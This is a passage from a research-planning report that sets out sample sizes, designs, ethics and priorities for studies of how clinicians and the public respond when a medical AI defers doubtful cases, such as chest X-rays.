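| Accuracy falls from 62% to | Independent decisions per arm | Decisions per arm at nine per person | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 770 | 1,390 | 155 |
| 57% | 1,510 | 2,720 | 302 |
| 58.5% | 3,070 | 5,520 | 613 |

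Jabbour and colleagues aimed for 250 clinicians in total, enough to detect a fall of 10 points in diagnostic accuracy. Their experiment could easily have missed a fall of 5 points.

Asking each person to make more decisions reduces the number of people needed, but by less and less. Even with 150 decisions each, the experiment would need 160 people per arm. A crossover design, in which everyone works under both conditions, would reduce the number much more. If the first condition did not affect decisions in the second (no carry-over), 151 people who made nine decisions under each condition could replace the 604 needed to compare two separate arms. A crossover may therefore be justified for comparing two wordings of a notice, where carry-over is probably small.

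The figure of 302 people per arm is a minimum for three reasons. It allows for only one comparison, and testing four with a standard correction for multiple tests would take about 430. Detecting a change in missed treatments also takes more people than detecting a change in overall accuracy, because only decisions about patients who need treatment count. If four of the nine decisions concern such patients, detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 36% takes about 450 people per arm. Finally, if an experiment with 302 people per arm showed no difference in accuracy, the true difference could still be about 3.5 points in either direction, which is as large as the gain from the notice in the wildlife experiment.

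The study also needs enough different cases. If a notice helps with some patients and harms others, a thousand clinicians judging the same nine patients will not show its average effect. The researchers should draw each person's cases from a large pool and account for differences between cases as well as between people. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti and colleagues accounted for both in their analysis and chose their sample size by simulating the experiment many times. Simulation would also suit the five-arm design, because the simple formula ignores variation between cases.

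Studies need to recruit extra participants to allow for exclusions. Pesenti and colleagues excluded 74 of 300 recruits, and Wolczynski and colleagues excluded 145 of 600, about a quarter in each case. An online experiment would therefore need about 2,000 recruits to end with 1,510. Every arm should use the same checks so that exclusions don't make the groups differ.

Payments to participants would be modest. At the £7 each that Bondi and colleagues paid, 1,510 members of the public would cost about £10,600. At the $50 each that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians, the same number of clinicians would cost about $75,500, but recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because that is nearly six times as many as Jabbour and colleagues recruited. It makes sense to run all five arms with the public first to narrow down the wordings, then repeat the most important comparisons with clinicians,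 because results from the public couldn't establish what clinicians do.

### A staggered trial in hospitals

An online experiment cannot show whether patients fare better. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched for studies up to May 2026 and found few AI models that hospitals had both put into use and evaluated for their effect on care. Jabbour and colleagues also call for a test in a real clinical setting.

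A stepped-wedge trial would suit this question. All hospitals start with their existing system and switch to the new one at different times, in random order. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes such a trial in ten US hospitals. After a 24-week baseline period, one hospital changed its practice every two weeks until all ten had done so. Researchers already use this design for medical AI. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a Korean trial that introduced a warning system in four hospitals. The researchers expect to submit their first results in 2027. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a plan to introduce AI city by city in Brazil.

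For deferral, the hospitals could begin with software that gives a prediction for every chest X-ray, then switch to a version that defers doubtful ones, using the notice that did best in the five-arm experiment. The software should record from the start which X-rays it would have deferred, so that researchers can compare the same kind of case before and after the switch. The main outcome would be the share of patients with a missed illness, counting both deferred and answered cases, and a fall in that share would justify the switch.

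Pneumonia is more common in winter, so a hospital that switched versions in autumn might see more cases afterwards for reasons unrelated to the software. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, distinguish two ways to analyse such data. Researchers can compare each hospital with itself before the switch, though trends over time can distort the result, or they can compare hospitals that have switched with hospitals that haven't during the same weeks. Most trials combine both. Carry-over is also a risk here, because the same radiologists work with both versions.

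The trial also has to allow for similarities between patients in the same hospital. If each hospital supplies 500 deferred X-rays and the correlation within hospitals is only 0.01, the required number of decisions rises sixfold. A trial with two parallel groups would then need about 18 hospitals in each group, but a calculation that ignored the correlation would give three. This mistake is common. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 85 reports, of which 71 gave a sample size calculation and only 59 allowed for clustering. A stepped-wedge trial can need fewer hospitals than a parallel one when clusters are large, but Hargreaves and colleagues recommend using simulation to find the number.

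They also warn researchers against choosing this design for convenience. It requires repeated training, and hospitals that wait a long time for the change may drop out. It is best suited to changes that hospitals already plan to introduce in phases. One advantage, according to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, is that it can show how an effect changes over time, because the first hospitals use the new version for longest.

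### Learning and loss of skill over months

With experience, people could get better or worse at deciding deferred cases. A radiologist may gradually learn what a missing score means but also lose her sense of what an ordinary scan looks like. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) traces concern about this kind of loss to Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation erodes the skill and attention people need when it fails. Wolczynski and colleagues call for longer studies of professionals, since their own experiment took about 15 minutes.

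Accuracy on deferred cases could stay the same despite both changes, for example if better understanding of the notice raised it by 4 points and loss of skill lowered it by 4. The study therefore also needs regular tests without AI, using scans with known diagnoses in the proportions radiologists normally see.

A year-long study could randomly assign radiologists to three groups. One would read every scan, another only the deferred scans, and a third the deferred scans plus a tenth of the routine ones. All three groups would take a test without AI at the start and every three months. Half of each group could receive quick feedback on deferred cases, to test whether people need such feedback to learn what deferral means. If skill declined in the group that read only deferred scans but not in the group that also read some routine ones, hospitals should keep giving staff some routine work that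 the model could do.

Testing radiologists at the start makes the study feasible. With 100 scans per test and the same correlation of 0.1, detecting a 5-point difference from the final test alone takes about 165 radiologists per group. Comparing each radiologist's change since the start could reduce this to about 27 if everyone in a group changed by the same amount. Radiologists will change by different amounts, so the number needed is between these two figures.

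### Experiments on blame and liability

An experiment with vignettes (short invented cases) could test whether people judge an abstention less harshly than a wrong answer. In every version, a dermatologist has two minutes to look at a mole and wrongly calls it harmless. The AI either also called it harmless or abstained. Either another doctor finds the melanoma in time or the patient dies. The clinic may or may not have told the dermatologist that moles like this one are often melanomas.

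Crossing these three factors gives eight versions. A ninth, in which the dermatologist works without AI, would show how much blame the AI's involvement adds or removes. Each participant would read one version and separately rate how much blame the dermatologist, the clinic, the developer and the AI deserve. Because the mistake is the same in every version, any effect of the patient's death on blame would show how much luck influences people's judgments.

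If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 5-point difference in blame between abstention and a wrong answer takes about 790 people across the eight versions. It would be more useful to test whether that difference depends on what the dermatologist knew, but detecting a 5-point change in the difference takes four times as many people, about 3,140. If people blamed her more after an abstention even when the clinic had told her nothing, deferral would expose staff to blame for conditions they didn't set. Clinics should then include those conditions in any account they give to patients.

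One experiment would ask mock jurors to decide a case in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed after an AI system has either missed it too or abstained. In half of the abstention versions, jurors would also learn that the system had predicted a bleed but the prediction was not shown. They would decide whether the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer are each liable, and divide the damages among them. The experiment would include legal instructions and expert witnesses, which several earlier juror experiments lacked.

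To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of verdicts against the radiologist, a study would need about 385 jurors per version if they decide alone, or about 2,310 if they deliberate in groups of six and each group gives one verdict. Researchers could test every version with individual jurors and use deliberating juries only for the versions that differ most. If the hidden prediction counted against radiologists, hospitals would need evidence of what was on the screen.

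### What to record at every deferral

Hospitals could collect much of the missing evidence in ordinary use if they kept comparable records. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model with three outputs, "yes", "no" and "to be determined", and treats deferral as a result that auditors can check. A record that says only "no prediction" is not enough to study how people respond. A shared format should cover at least the following:

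- the model's version, its confidence, the rule that triggered the deferral and any prediction it withheld
- the exact wording of the notice, and any other predictions on the screen
- when the case arrived, when someone opened it and when they decided
- the person's role, and how many deferred cases they had already handled that day
- the decision and, once known, whether it was right

The log should also include answered cases, because the total number of mistakes can't be calculated without them. Some cases should be judged by more than one person. Leitão points out that learning to defer normally requires a prediction from every person for every training case, but in ordinary work only one person decides each case. Sending a small random sample of cases to a second reader would provide some of those data and reveal confident mistakes by the model. For chatbots, the log should also record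 what the user did next, as Karnatak and colleagues advise.

Logs become much more useful if hospitals vary the notice at random. If ten hospitals each deferred 50 cases a week and the software randomly chose one of two wordings for each case, they would take about six weeks to collect the roughly 3,020 cases needed to detect a 5-point difference. It would take twelve weeks if they learned the correct diagnosis for only half of the cases. Pooled data should identify staff by role, not by name, to keep the data out of appraisals.

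### Measuring accuracy and blame together

Psychologists usually measure decisions, while legal researchers measure verdicts. Their results can show what a hospital gives up by choosing one notice over another only if they study the same notices. A notice that says "the system could not assess this scan reliably" might make a radiologist more careful and also convince a jury that she had a clear warning. It would then protect patients but expose her to more blame for the mistakes she still made.

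Researchers could measure how each notice affects both accuracy and blame by showing the screens and mistakes from the five-arm experiment to a second group of participants, who would judge the people who made the mistakes. If one notice did better on both, the choice would be easy. If the notice that led to the most accurate decisions also led to the most blame, a hospital could still adopt it and agree in advance to take responsibility for mistakes caused by lack of time or information.

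Researchers should measure satisfaction both with single replies and with the whole system, as Nahar and colleagues recommend. They should also analyze confident users separately from others. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-rated experts and other participants changed in opposite directions, and the two changes almost cancel out when weighted by group size.

### Limits on testing with real patients

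Some arms of the five-arm experiment must not involve real patients, because no hospital should show doctors predictions it knows to be wrong or hide predictions it has good reason to think would help. A trial is ethical only if there is real uncertainty about which version is better. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that without such uncertainty, researchers cannot justify making some hospitals wait.

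Researchers often ask ethics boards to waive patients' consent when a trial adds minimal risk. The board for the antibiotic trial granted a waiver. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System*, a protocol for a trial in intensive care units, requires consent from doctors and nurses but not from patients. A waiver seems reasonable for a trial that compares two clear notices in a system that already defers. A waiver is harder to defend for a trial that introduces deferral. Jabbour and colleagues warn that clinical trials of this kind carry risks, and their results suggest that doctors may miss treatments after a system defers.

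A second doctor could reduce the danger by reviewing every deferred case before treatment begins. The trial could still measure how the first doctor responded to the notice, but no longer the full effect on patients' health. An independent committee should also track missed illnesses during the trial and stop it if their number exceeds a limit set in advance. The staff are research subjects too, and before they consent they need to know who can see their mistakes and whether a court could obtain the records.

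### Which studies should come first?

This ranking is a judgement of how much each study would change practice relative to its cost. The study sizes are the approximate minimums calculated above.

| Study | Approximate size | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five-arm experiment | 1,510 people | Very high | Moderate |
| 2. Shared deferral logs | Ten or more hospitals | Very high | Moderate |
| 3. Blame vignettes | 3,140 people | Moderate | Low |
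| 4. Learning and loss of skill | 27 to 165 professionals per group, for a year | High | High |
| 5. Staggered hospital trial | Probably ten or more hospitals | Very high | Very high |
| 6. Mock-juror trial | 385 jurors per version | Moderate | Moderate to high |

The five-arm experiment comes first because the other studies need a notice to test and it puts no patients at risk. Work on the logs can start at the same time, since agreeing on a format may take longer than any of the experiments. The vignettes rank above more valuable studies because they cost little and can use the same cases.

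The hospital trial would give the most direct evidence about patients, but if the notice were badly worded, the trial would waste years and might harm people. The trial should have higher priority where hospitals have already decided to introduce deferral in phases, because randomizing the start dates would add little to the cost.
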